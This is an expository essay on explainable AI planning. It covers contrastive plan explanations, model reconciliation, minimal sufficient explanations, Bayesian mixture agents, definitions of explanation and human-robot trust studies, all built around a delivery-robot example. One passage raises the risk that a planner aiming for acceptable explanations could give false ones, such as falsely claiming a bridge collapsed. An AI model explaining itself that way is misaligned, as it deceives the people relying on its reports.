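This is the easiest kind of planner to explain, because every item in the model already refers to a bridge, a pass or a number of minutes. The model therefore passes the content test without any interpretation, but reading it out is still a poor answer. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) turns models like this into arguments that an agent should take an action because its preconditions hold and it leads to a state in which the goal holds. For the robot, the argument is that it is at the depot, the road leads to the address and the parcel has to get there. Waiting for the bridge to open would also get the parcel there, so the argument doesn't explain why the robot took the road instead.

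Explainable AI planning, a field that took shape in the late 2010s, mostly looks for better answers than this. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* gives two reasons why a person may not accept a good plan. The person may be unable to work through as many possibilities as the planner, or may have a different model of the situation. The field uses a different method of explanation for each.

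### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, first studied what people ask about plans. They showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. For two of the animations, they had told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, which helps explain the high proportion. But for the third, which had no such instruction, 65 of 67 questions were still "why" questions. Nearly all of them came with an alternative, stated or implied.

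Their method, model restriction, uses the alternative as follows:

1. Turn the foil into a constraint on the plan.
2. Add the constraint to the model. Any plan that solves the restricted problem also solves the original one.
3. Run the same planner on the restricted problem.
4. Check the new plan against the original model, and show the two plans side by side with their costs.

The person can then accept one of the plans or ask another question, which adds a further constraint.

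Suppose the customer asks why the robot took the road rather than the bridge. The method then requires the plan to include crossing the bridge. PDDL has no direct way to require an action, so the method gives "cross the bridge" an extra effect, the fact "has crossed the bridge", and adds that fact to the goal. The robot now has to drive to the barrier, wait 25 minutes and cross, arriving at 9:35. The customer sees this 35-minute plan next to the original 20-minute one.

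The planner can sometimes satisfy a constraint without answering the question. If the model includes the return trip and counts only the minutes until the parcel arrives, the robot could deliver by road and cross the bridge on the way home. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) gives an example with two packages and two trucks. A user who wants to keep one truck in reserve asks for the second package to go in the first truck. The planner puts it there, moves the first package to the second truck, and sends out both trucks.

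Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the demanded action to contribute to the goal. In their warehouse example, the original plan takes 20 time units, and a user asks why a robot did not set up a particular shelf. With the simple constraint, the robot sets up the shelf, nobody uses it, and the plan takes 23 units. With the stronger constraint, the robot puts a pallet on the shelf, picks it up again and carries it to its real destination, and the plan takes 29 units. Setting up the shelf is now part of the delivery, but this is probably not what the user had in mind.

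The explanation therefore has to use the foil the person has in mind, which people don't always state. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, suggests asking the user to specify it. In its tests, contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones, and their median length did not increase as the full explanations got longer.

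Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, found in a pilot study that lay users struggled to think of questions. Their system suggests questions and uses language models to translate between everyday language and the planner's formal language. Conventional planning algorithms work out the answers. The system also handles requests that no plan can meet. For example, if a parent wants to cook dinner on the evening of a child's match, it computes that the two goals conflict and replies that the plan would have to leave out the match.

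Krarup and colleagues tested their own system with 20 people. The ten who saw the two plans with differences and costs highlighted gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, while the ten who saw the plans without highlighting gave a median of 3. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind a particular action, which comparing the plans does not explain.

### Correcting the customer's model

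Model reconciliation tells the person what they had wrong, whereas model restriction leaves them to work it out. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues criticise earlier planners for explaining themselves in a "soliloquy", entirely in terms of their own model. In their example, the Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will see the tucking as a wasted step. The explanation makes one correction to that person's model, adding that the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves.

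In their definition, the robot has a model and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in it, and the person has a different model. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, all of them true in the robot's model. It is complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model $\widehat{M}$:

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, \widehat{M})$$

Here $C(\pi, \widehat{M})$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ under $\widehat{M}$. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest complete set of corrections. The system finds it by starting from the person's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the plan is the best one under the corrected model.

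Suppose the customer wrongly believes that the bridge is open, the robot has a ferry pass, and the road takes 25 minutes. The table gives the minutes for each route.

| Route | Robot's model | Customer's model | Bridge corrected | Bridge and ferry corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 35 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Ferry | impossible | 15 | 15 | impossible |
| Road | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Best route | road | bridge | ferry | road |

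Making the road the best route in the customer's model takes two corrections, one to the bridge and one to the ferry, so the explanation is "the bridge is closed until 9:30 and I don't have a ferry pass". The customer still has the wrong time for the road, but that doesn't change which route is best. If the customer asked only why the robot didn't take the bridge, correcting the bridge is enough, because 25 minutes by road is faster than 35 by bridge.

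A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose Fetch's owner accepts that moving requires a tucked arm and later hears that it also requires crouching. The owner doesn't know that tucking makes the robot crouch, so the plan now seems to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that no further true correction can overturn.

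How much a minimally complete explanation can leave out depends on the problem. In tests with ten differences between the models, these explanations needed two or three corrections in a block-stacking domain and one or two in a planetary rover domain. In a logistics domain with five differences, they needed four or five. The search for them also slows as the number of differences grows. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

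A bigger difficulty is that the system needs to know the person's model. The 2017 paper assumes that the system has this model in PDDL and that the person can plan as well as the machine. Krarup and colleagues' method needs neither assumption, only a shared vocabulary. According to the survey, some later reconciliation methods allow for several possible models of the person, and others learn to predict which information will make a plan acceptable to them.

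Aiming for explanations that people will accept is risky. The 2017 paper points out that a planner could produce explanations it "knows are not true" if its corrections did not have to be true. Falsely telling the customer that the bridge has collapsed would make the road look just as good as truthfully telling them that the bridge opens at 9:30.

### Testing reconciliation on people

In a follow-up, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an accurate map, while its commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Since then, rubble has blocked some paths and others have opened up.

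In the first experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to convince the commander that the plan was correct and optimal, and they most often marked every difference between the two maps. Another ten had to do this with as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People do explain this way when asked to be brief, but the setup gave them few other ways to explain, and many added notes in their own words. Some compared the cost of the plan with the cost of a particular alternative. Some left out corrections that the commander could infer from watching the robot, such as that a corridor is clear when the robot has just come through it.

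In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander on the same 12 maps. They saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could also pass without losing points, or give up 5 points for an explanation. The explanation listed every difference between the maps, only the differences affecting actions in the plan, or a minimally complete set.

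Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer with all three types of explanation, and most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right answer after a complete explanation was always "optimal", so a participant who simply trusted the robot would have done well. The explanations limited to the plan's actions are a better check, because on some maps they did not prove that the plan was optimal, and participants mostly judged those correctly too. The experiment also had no condition with a different style of explanation, and participants did not have to predict the robot's next plan, which the understanding test requires.

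The study also tested having the robot avoid explanations by choosing the plan that looks best on the commander's map. These plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the map. Participants still paid for an explanation of the plans chosen to fit their map about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to people being imperfect planners.

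### The fewest reasons that settle a choice

Plans with uncertain outcomes need a different treatment, because the case for an action is an average over many possible futures. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest part of that average that is enough to prove the action best. A Markov decision process is a planning problem in which actions have uncertain results, the agent can always observe the current state, and it tries to maximise the expected total of the rewards it earns for states or actions.

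Khan and colleagues rewrite this total as a sum of terms. Each term multiplies a reward by the number of times the agent can expect to earn it. They sort the terms by how much they contribute and keep the first *k*. For the terms they leave out, they assume the lowest possible reward. The explanation is sufficient if the total still beats every other action *a*:

$$\sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i \bar{r}_i > Q(a)$$

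Here $r_i$ is a reward, $\lambda_i$ is the expected number of times the agent earns it, $\bar{r}_i$ is the lowest value that reward can take, and $Q(a)$ is the full expected total for the other action. The smallest *k* that works gives the minimal sufficient explanation.

Suppose the delivery robot now earns 10 points for arriving within 30 minutes, 2 for keeping the parcel dry, 3 for finishing with its battery at least half full, and nothing for any goal it misses. The probability that the bridge is closed is 0.5, as it was after the sensor's report.

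| Reward | Road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| On time (10 points) | 1.0 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Dry parcel (2 points) | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Battery (3 points) | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Total | 12.4 | 9.5 |

The on-time term for the road is 10, which is more than the bridge's total, so that term alone is enough to explain the choice. If the probability of a closed bridge falls to 0.3, the bridge's total rises to 11.5. The road is still best, but the explanation must now include the dry-parcel term, which brings the road's sum to 11.8. A longer explanation therefore indicates a closer decision.

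The second version also shows a weakness. The parcel is just as likely to stay dry on the bridge, so although the dry-parcel term helps to prove that the road is best, it doesn't distinguish the two routes and fails Lipton's condition for explaining a contrast. One of the paper's own examples has the same problem. It recommends two computer science courses because taking them is likely to complete the degree requirement on time, and adds that the probability is "as high as any other action".

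Khan and colleagues computed explanations for this course adviser, whose model has 117 million states, and for a system that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. The explanations never needed more than two of the adviser's four terms or, across 382 starting situations, more than six of the handwashing system's 19.

Khan and colleagues then showed 37 students five recommendations each, three with the system's explanations and two with explanations from human advisers. Students said they understood the system's explanation without further information in 59% of cases. They at first disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of these. In most of the others, the student cared about something the model left out, such as their own interests. Students also kept asking why one choice was better than another, so the researchers extended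 the system to show the same terms for the student's preferred option.

### The explanation is a difference

The first two methods need the planner's model to produce an explanation, but the explanation itself is a difference between two plans (model restriction) or between two models (model reconciliation). The same choice can therefore need different explanations for different people. The customer needs to be told about the bridge and the ferry pass. The technician needs no explanation, having entered both facts and being able to see that 20 minutes is the quickest option left.

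It also means that the explanation is usually not in the robot's memory when it acts. The robot did not have to compute the 35-minute plan for the bridge until the customer asked, and the list of corrections depends on what the customer believes. With a written model, anyone can compute both by changing one line and running the planner again.

### Does it matter how the planner found the plan?

All this justifies the plan by showing that the road is a good choice, but it doesn't show how the planner arrived at it. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations "cannot directly address questions the user might have about the planning process". Borgo and colleagues argue that users don't need to know the process, and that a plan is justified by being at least as good as the one the user would have chosen.

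This reply is sound for a planner that always finds the best plan. Unless two plans tie, the model determines the choice, and any other correct planner would have made the same one. If the bridge had been open at 9:00, the robot would have taken it, so the opening time passes the causal test. The order in which the planner examined the routes made no difference.

But many planners don't guarantee the best plan. Planning with durations and quantities is so hard in general that programs often return a good plan without looking further. In their tests, Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to benchmark problems. On one hard problem about moving and stacking crates, a constraint cut the length of the plan from 256 to 171. If a user had asked why the planner hadn't chosen the shorter plan, the correct answer would have been that there was no good reason. The reason the planner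 missed the better plan lies in its search, and comparing the two plans doesn't reveal it.

Justification can mislead even when the plan is the best one, as with the robot that always took the road after dark. An ordinary search can cause the same problem. Suppose the robot's planner always tries the road first and stops at the first route that takes under 30 minutes. The customer would get the same comparison as before, 20 minutes against 35, but this robot would have taken the road even if the bridge had been open and the route over it had taken 10 minutes.

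To find out whether the robot chose its route because of the opening time, we can change that time to 9:00, run the robot's own planner again and see whether the route changes. With a written model this takes one edit. Forcing the bridge into the plan or correcting the customer's model doesn't answer the question, because both methods only show which plan is better. If the route stays the same after the edit, someone has to look at the search itself. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati list tools for this in their survey, such as an interactive display of the search tree, and consider them useful to people who design planning algorithms but not to end users.

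## Bayesian agents that average over many models

The robot in the previous section had a single model, so anyone could test an explanation by editing that model and running the planner again. An agent often doesn't know which model is right. A Bayesian agent keeps several models, gives each a probability, and picks the action with the best average result across them.

Suppose the delivery robot considers three hypotheses about the bridge, with starting probabilities of 0.8 for "open", 0.1 for "closed for repairs" and 0.1 for "closed by flood". Its sensor, which is better than before, reports "closed" with probability 0.9 when the bridge is closed and 0.15 when it is open. Today it reports "closed". The table applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the probability of this report under that hypothesis, then dividing each product by their total, 0.30.

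| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the report | Product | Probability after | Bridge time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 10 minutes |
| Closed for repairs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 40 minutes |
| Closed by flood | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 40 minutes |

The bridge now takes 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 40 = 28 minutes on average. The road takes 20, so the robot chooses the road.

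But the most probable of the three hypotheses is that the bridge is open, and in that case the bridge is 10 minutes faster. The robot didn't take the bridge, so that hypothesis can't explain its choice.

### The mixture

The weighted combination of models is called a mixture. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, define it as a weighted sum, which in simplified notation is

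$$\xi(\text{data}) = w_1\,\rho_1(\text{data}) + w_2\,\rho_2(\text{data}) + \dots$$

Here $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and so on are the models, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and so on are their starting weights. The data are the observations and rewards that follow the agent's actions. Each model gives them a probability, and $\xi$ is the weighted average of these probabilities. After each new observation $e$, the agent updates every weight:

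$$\text{new } w_i = w_i \times \frac{\rho_i(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

In the example, $\xi(e)$ is 0.30. The report had a probability of 0.15 under "open", so the weight of "open" halves. The weights of the two closures triple.

Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture of models is itself a model, so a planner can use it as it would a single one. They also prove that the mixture predicts well if it contains a good model. If the true environment is in the mixture with starting weight $w$, the mixture's expected squared prediction errors sum to at most $-\ln w$ over all time, which is about 2.3 for $w = 0.1$.

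An agent can predict well without finding out which hypothesis is true, though. "Closed for repairs" and "closed by flood" imply the same probability for a sensor report and the same 40 minutes for a trip, so their weights stay equal however many reports and trips the robot collects. The robot could become almost certain that the bridge is closed without ever learning why.

### AIXI and a version that computers can run

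AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined, has the largest set of models that a computer could in principle simulate. It treats its environment as an unknown program. Veness and colleagues give the full formula for its choices, which amounts to finding the best plan $\pi$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(q, \pi)$$

A plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations and rewards the agent might receive over a fixed number of steps. $R(q, \pi)$ is the total reward the plan would earn in those steps if the program *q* were the environment. The sum over *q* is the mixture, which includes every program that would have produced the agent's observations and rewards so far, given its actions. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. The rest of the formula describes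 planning, in which the agent compares every possible plan and takes the first action of the best one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* notes that finding AIXI's best action is uncomputable in the general case, so no computer can do it, however much time it has. Veness and colleagues regard AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that can guide practical designs. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, summarises flaws in that definition. AIXI may explore too little to find the best behaviour, and with a bad choice of starting weights it can do badly however long it runs.

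MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent that Veness and colleagues built, approximates both parts of the formula. For learning, it uses a version of Context Tree Weighting, a data compression algorithm, to average over prediction suffix trees. These are simple models that predict the next bit from the last few bits. There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits, and the algorithm computes their weighted total without listing them. Each tree is a hypothesis about a pattern of bits and contains nothing about a bridge, so it fails the content test unless someone translates it.

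MC-AIXI-CTW plans with a version of Monte Carlo tree search in which each node represents a history of actions and observations. Each simulation draws its observations from the mixture and updates the weights as it goes, just as the agent would if it really saw them. The bridge would be open in about 40% of the robot's simulated trips to it.

The tree stores the results of these simulations but not the hypotheses behind them. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), each node holds an estimate of future reward and a visit count. The robot's tree would therefore show 28 minutes for the bridge, but not that this is an average of one short trip and two long ones. An engineer can recover the parts by evaluating the same plan separately under each hypothesis and multiplying each result by that hypothesis's weight. "Open" contributes 4 of the 28 minutes, and each of the two closures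 contributes 12.

### No single hypothesis made the difference

We can apply the causal test to the hypotheses by deleting them one at a time and scaling up the probabilities of the others to sum to 1. Without "open", the bridge takes 40 minutes. Without "closed for repairs", the probability of "open" is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and the bridge takes about 23 minutes on average. Deleting "closed by flood" gives the same result. The robot takes the road in all three cases, so no single hypothesis was necessary for the choice.

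This result depends on where the deleted weight goes. If the whole 0.3 from "closed for repairs" moves to "open", the bridge takes 19 minutes and the robot crosses it. Woodward's account concerns what happens when we change one factor by itself, but the weights have to add up to 1, so we can't change only one of them.

The total weight on closure avoids this problem. The total is 0.6 and the robot switches routes at 1/3, so any change that takes the total below 1/3 sends the robot over the bridge. The explanation "It gave a 60% chance to the bridge being closed" therefore passes the causal test, and a customer can understand it without hearing about floods or repairs.

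An agent may choose an action that is not best under any one of its hypotheses. Suppose the robot can ask the river authority whether the bridge is open, which takes 2 minutes and always gives the right answer. It would then take the bridge 40% of the time and the road 60% of the time, for an average of 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 18 minutes. This is faster than taking either route without asking, so the robot asks. Asking would waste 2 minutes if the robot already knew whether the bridge was open, so only its uncertainty explains the choice. Veness and colleagues point out that an agent planning with a mixture of models gathers information like this whenever doing so would raise its expected reward.

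Aslanides and colleagues show a similar case in a simulated maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The agent knows the layout but not which tile contains a reward dispenser, so it has one hypothesis for each tile. A picture shows the maze partway through the search, with each tile shaded by its probability. The agent has by then ruled out most of the top-left corner, where it started, and it heads deeper into the maze. The combined probability of the unexplored area, rather than that of any single tile, explains this move and is visible in the shading.

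Other agents do act on a single hypothesis. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one at random according to the weights and acts on it for a while as if it were true. A delivery robot that drew a new hypothesis for each trip would take the bridge 40% of the time and average 23.2 minutes per trip, compared with 20 for the robot that averages over its hypotheses. Its choices would be easier to explain, because we could accurately say that it took the bridge because it was acting on the hypothesis that the bridge was open, although it drew that hypothesis at random.

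In the maze experiments, Thompson sampling did worse than averaging when both agents had the same number of search samples, and the gap narrowed when both had the same computing time. But in simple mazes without randomness, an agent that acted on only the simplest hypothesis until an observation contradicted it beat the averaging agent.

### Explanation as a reduction in surprise

Several researchers have tried to define explanation for this kind of probabilistic system. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that an explanation makes a surprising fact less surprising. Someone who asks why David has the flu already knows that he has it, so they give the flu probability 1, and no answer can raise that. Gärdenfors therefore judges the answer relative to the "contraction" of their beliefs, the closest belief state in which they don't accept the fact.

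Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, state the definition as follows. With $\Pr$ for the person's present probabilities and $\Pr_E^-$ for the contracted ones, *X* explains *E* if

$$\Pr\nolimits_E^-(E \mid X) > \Pr\nolimits_E^-(E) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(X) < 1$$

The second condition means that the person doesn't already know *X*. In Gärdenfors's example, Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A close friend who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that 70% of asbestos workers develop the disease, while a doctor who knows the risk from asbestos needs to hear about Johansson's job.

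Chajewska and Halpern measure explanatory power by the ratio $\Pr_E^-(E \mid X) / \Pr_E^-(E)$. For the sensor's "closed" report, the ratio is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 for "open" and 0.9/0.30 = 3 for each closure. The report multiplied the weights by these same factors. On Gärdenfors's definition, either closure explains the report and an open bridge doesn't, which seems right.

But the definition also lets in bad explanations:

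- "The sensor reported 'closed' and a coin landed heads" explains the report better than anything else, because it raises the report's probability to 1.
- Adding an irrelevant fact to a good explanation leaves it exactly as good.
- A rare disease and a common one explain a symptom equally well if both make it equally likely.
- A symptom explains the disease that causes it, because it raises the disease's probability.

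*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) discusses another example, from Wesley Salmon. A man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Someone who knows what the pills do, but not that men can't become pregnant, will be less surprised by this after hearing that he took them, although the pills had nothing to do with it.

### The most probable explanation

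In Judea Pearl's approach, an explanation of the evidence *E* is a complete description *w* of a world in which *E* is true, and the best explanation is the one with the highest $\Pr(w \mid E)$. For the robot, this is the world in which the bridge is open and the sensor gave a false alarm, which has probability 0.4. That may be a reasonable guess about the world, but it is an odd explanation of why the sensor reported "closed".

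Chajewska and Halpern's main objection is that the best explanation depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. They take an example from Pearl himself. A patient has a symptom that leaves an 80% chance of perfect health and a 20% chance of a fatal disease, so the best explanation is that the patient is healthy. If we add eight equally likely holidays that a healthy patient might take next year, each combination of health and a holiday has a probability of 10%, and the best explanation becomes the fatal disease.

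The robot's hypotheses have the same problem. If we merge the two closures into one hypothesis, "closed" is more probable than "open", at 0.6 to 0.4. "Open" becomes the most probable hypothesis if we split them. The average time for the bridge is 28 minutes either way, so the robot still takes the road. The most probable explanation can therefore change while the choice stays the same.

The two definitions can disagree completely. Chajewska and Halpern imagine a bag of 100 coins, of which 99 land heads nine times out of ten and one lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets tails. The most probable explanation is that the coin is one of the 99, with a probability of about 0.92, although the toss lowered that probability from 0.99. Under Gärdenfors's definition, the better explanation is that the odd coin was drawn, because that would make tails about eight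 times as likely as it was before anyone knew which coin was drawn, even though there was only a 1% chance of drawing it.

Chajewska and Halpern's own proposal keeps parts of both definitions and adds causation. An explanation consists of a causal mechanism and some facts that come before *E* in that mechanism, and the asker must not already know all of this. One explanation is better than another if it is at least as good in both explanatory power and prior probability, and better in one. This solves the problem of irrelevant additions, since they make an explanation less probable without making it more powerful. The causal requirement also rules out the symptom as an explanation of the disease.

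For the sensor report, the proposal ranks "closed" above "closed for repairs" because both have an explanatory power of 3, but "closed" has a prior probability of 0.2 and "closed for repairs" only 0.1. It doesn't rank "closed" against "open", which has less explanatory power but a prior probability of 0.8. In such cases the user has to decide whether explanatory power or prior probability matters more. Chajewska and Halpern admit that their ordering leaves too many pairs unranked.

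They also have trouble with explanations that use "or". They would like to explain three heads in a row by saying that someone drew one of the coins biased towards heads, but allowing "this coin or that one" also lets in silly combinations. They suggest adding a variable for the type of coin, but have no principle for when to do this. A planning agent provides one, because we can merge two hypotheses if they predict the same results for every available action, as the two closures do. If the flood also slowed the road, we would have to keep them separate.

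### Causes that the asker doesn't know

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation as a fact that the asker isn't certain of but which, if true, would be an actual cause of what happened. Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, gives a revised version. It represents what the asker knows by a set $\mathcal{K}$ of causal settings. Each setting is a causal model, which specifies how some variables depend on others, together with values for the outside factors. A fact *X* explains *E* relative to $\mathcal{K}$ under these conditions:

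- **EX1(a).** In every setting in $\mathcal{K}$ where *X* and *E* are both true, some part of *X* belongs to a cause of *E*.
- **EX1(b).** In every setting in $\mathcal{K}$, making *X* true brings about *E*.
- **EX2.** No smaller part of *X* meets both of these conditions.
- **EX3.** *X* and *E* are both true in at least one setting in $\mathcal{K}$.

The explanation is trivial if the asker could already infer *X* from *E*. The set can also cover uncertainty about how things work. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) does this by adding an outside factor whose value determines which model is correct, much as a mixture combines several models into one.

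In Halpern's forest fire example, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match on the same day. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, each is a cause, but only the two together are an explanation, because neither is enough alone. If either would have been enough, Halpern's definition counts the pair as the cause but neither one by itself, since removing one leaves the fire burning. Yet each one alone is an explanation to someone who knows how fires start but not what happened that day. The older definition by Halpern and Pearl counts each as a cause even in this case.

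After the "closed" report, either of the robot's two closure hypotheses, a flood or repairs, is enough to keep it on the road, just as either lightning or a match is enough to set dry wood alight. The robot would take the bridge only if it had neither hypothesis. To a technician who doesn't know which hypotheses are on the robot's list, "it allowed for a flood" and "it allowed for repairs" are both explanations. A technician who hears only about the flood might delete that hypothesis and be surprised when the robot still takes the road.

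"The sensor reported 'closed'" also satisfies the definition for someone who knows the program. The explanation is trivial if they are sure nothing else could send the robot down the road, because they can then infer the report from the route. "The bridge was closed for repairs" fails EX1(b), since the sensor misses one closure in ten and the robot would then drive to the bridge. Halpern allows explanations that meet the conditions only with high probability, and this one meets them with probability 0.9.

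Harding and colleagues start from Halpern and Pearl's approach but reject most of the clauses in the original definition, and they add a speaker who chooses what to tell the listener. In their example, Alice comes back from Rome with a tan. Bob knows that she would have one if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if something else, such as a tanning salon, had caused it. Five combinations of being in Rome, sunny weather and another cause are consistent with the tan. "Because I was in Rome" is true only if Rome was a cause of the tan, which leaves two combinations, both with sunny weather. Bob has therefore learned about the weather although Alice didn't mention it. Similarly, a customer who hears "because the sensor reported the bridge closed" learns that the robot's route depends on a sensor, even if they didn't know it had one.

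### Explaining a fact and explaining a belief

Chajewska and Halpern also distinguish explaining why someone believes a fact from explaining the fact itself, which people easily confuse. Suppose someone noticed wet grass this morning and believes that it rained last night. The wet grass explains the belief but not the rain. Similarly, David's symptom can explain why a doctor thinks he has a disease, but not why he has it.

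They still require an explanation of a belief to be causal, but the causes are different, because one belief can cause another in either direction. Believing that there is a storm can make someone believe that the barometer has fallen, and vice versa. They add that such beliefs should ultimately go back to an observation.

For the robot, the two questions are:

- Why is the bridge closed? The answer is a flood or repairs. The robot has no idea which, and it isn't even sure that the bridge is closed.
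- Why does the robot give a 60% chance to the bridge being closed? The sensor reported "closed", the sensor has certain error rates, and the robot started from 20%.

Closing the bridge causes the report, the report causes the robot's belief, and the robot's choice depends on that belief. The report therefore helps explain why the robot took the road, even when the report is wrong.

Why the bridge is closed and why the robot avoided it are different questions, and mixing them up produces bad answers. "Because my sensor reported it" doesn't explain why the bridge is closed. "Because there was a flood" is a bad answer to why the robot avoided the bridge, even if there was a flood, because the robot gave it only a 30% chance.

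Beliefs can also change in ways that need explaining. *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (Sember and Zukerman, 1989) gives an example with three competing hypotheses. New information raises the support for the first from 0.30 to 0.33 and for the second from 0.38 to 0.46, while support for the third falls from 0.32 to 0.21. Even so, belief in the first hypothesis falls from 0.45 to 0.43. Other evidence had already nearly ruled out the third hypothesis, so the first was effectively competing only with the second, which gained more support.

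Sember and Zukerman's method generates an explanation by temporarily ignoring hypotheses with little evidence behind them. They call such explanations "concocted" because each one picks out one part of the calculation and leaves out others that may matter. Going through every hypothesis would take far too long in a large network.

### Robots that tell people what they believe

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested whether a robot helps the people it works with by stating a belief or the observations behind it. Participants searched buildings in a simulated town. The robot entered each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. Participants who entered a dangerous building without protective gear died in the simulation and had to restart the search, but putting on the gear took time.

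The robot had a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone. It combined their readings into a probability that the building was dangerous, then used expected reward to choose whether to declare it safe or dangerous. Templates turned parts of this calculation into sentences. One group of participants heard only the declaration. Another also heard the robot's confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and a third heard what each of the three sensors had detected. The robot was always right for half of the participants. For the others, its faulty camera missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

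A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, adds a group that heard about only the chemical sensor and the camera. It covers 202 participants, and it shares data with the first paper, which analysed 140, so the two are not independent confirmations. These are the averages for the robot with the faulty camera:

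| | Declaration only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Participants' own rating of their understanding (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Explanations that covered three sensors or the robot's confidence helped participants a great deal. Those that covered only two sensors didn't, probably because one was the faulty camera and participants had nothing to check it against. The microphone could pick up a hostile conversation that the camera had missed. When the robot was always right, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

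Both a belief and the observations behind it can help people make better decisions, but they explain different things. People who hear "78%" can learn when to be careful, but not that the camera is broken. Wang and colleagues found it concerning that people who heard only the confidence still felt that they understood how the robot made its decisions. The study didn't test whether participants could diagnose the fault or predict the robot's next declaration. The companion paper excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations, which may have made those groups look somewhat better.

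*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) describes a later experiment with a robot that learned from its mistakes over 45 buildings. The robot learned a rule for turning sensor readings into declarations, rather than computing probabilities over hidden states. Some participants heard which readings had led to a declaration, and others also heard what the robot had changed after an error. Only the second group made significantly better decisions than people who heard no explanation.

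Gurney and colleagues also give a reason to distrust people's ratings of such robots. Both experiments scripted the sensor readings, so participants with the same version of the robot got the same advice, and their results differed only because of their choices to follow or ignore it. Even so, in the first experiment, participants who had made more correct decisions rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity. If people's own success affects how they rate a robot's character, it may also affect how they rate their understanding of it.

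## Explaining a Monte Carlo search tree

The robots in Wang, Pynadath and Hill's experiments looked only one decision ahead, so a few template sentences could describe the calculation. A program that uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) may sample thousands of futures, each many steps long, before it acts. People still write the model for many of these programs, for example by typing in the rules of a board game, but the program's choice also depends on which futures it happened to sample.

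### Same model, different choices

At a belief of 0.5, the bridge takes 25 minutes on average and the road takes 20. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the bridge's time with the hasty search again, this time with ten imagined trips. If the bridge is closed on three of the ten, the estimated average is 19 minutes and the robot takes the bridge. Three or fewer closures come up in about 17% of searches. With a hundred imagined trips, the robot would choose the bridge in fewer than one search in a thousand.

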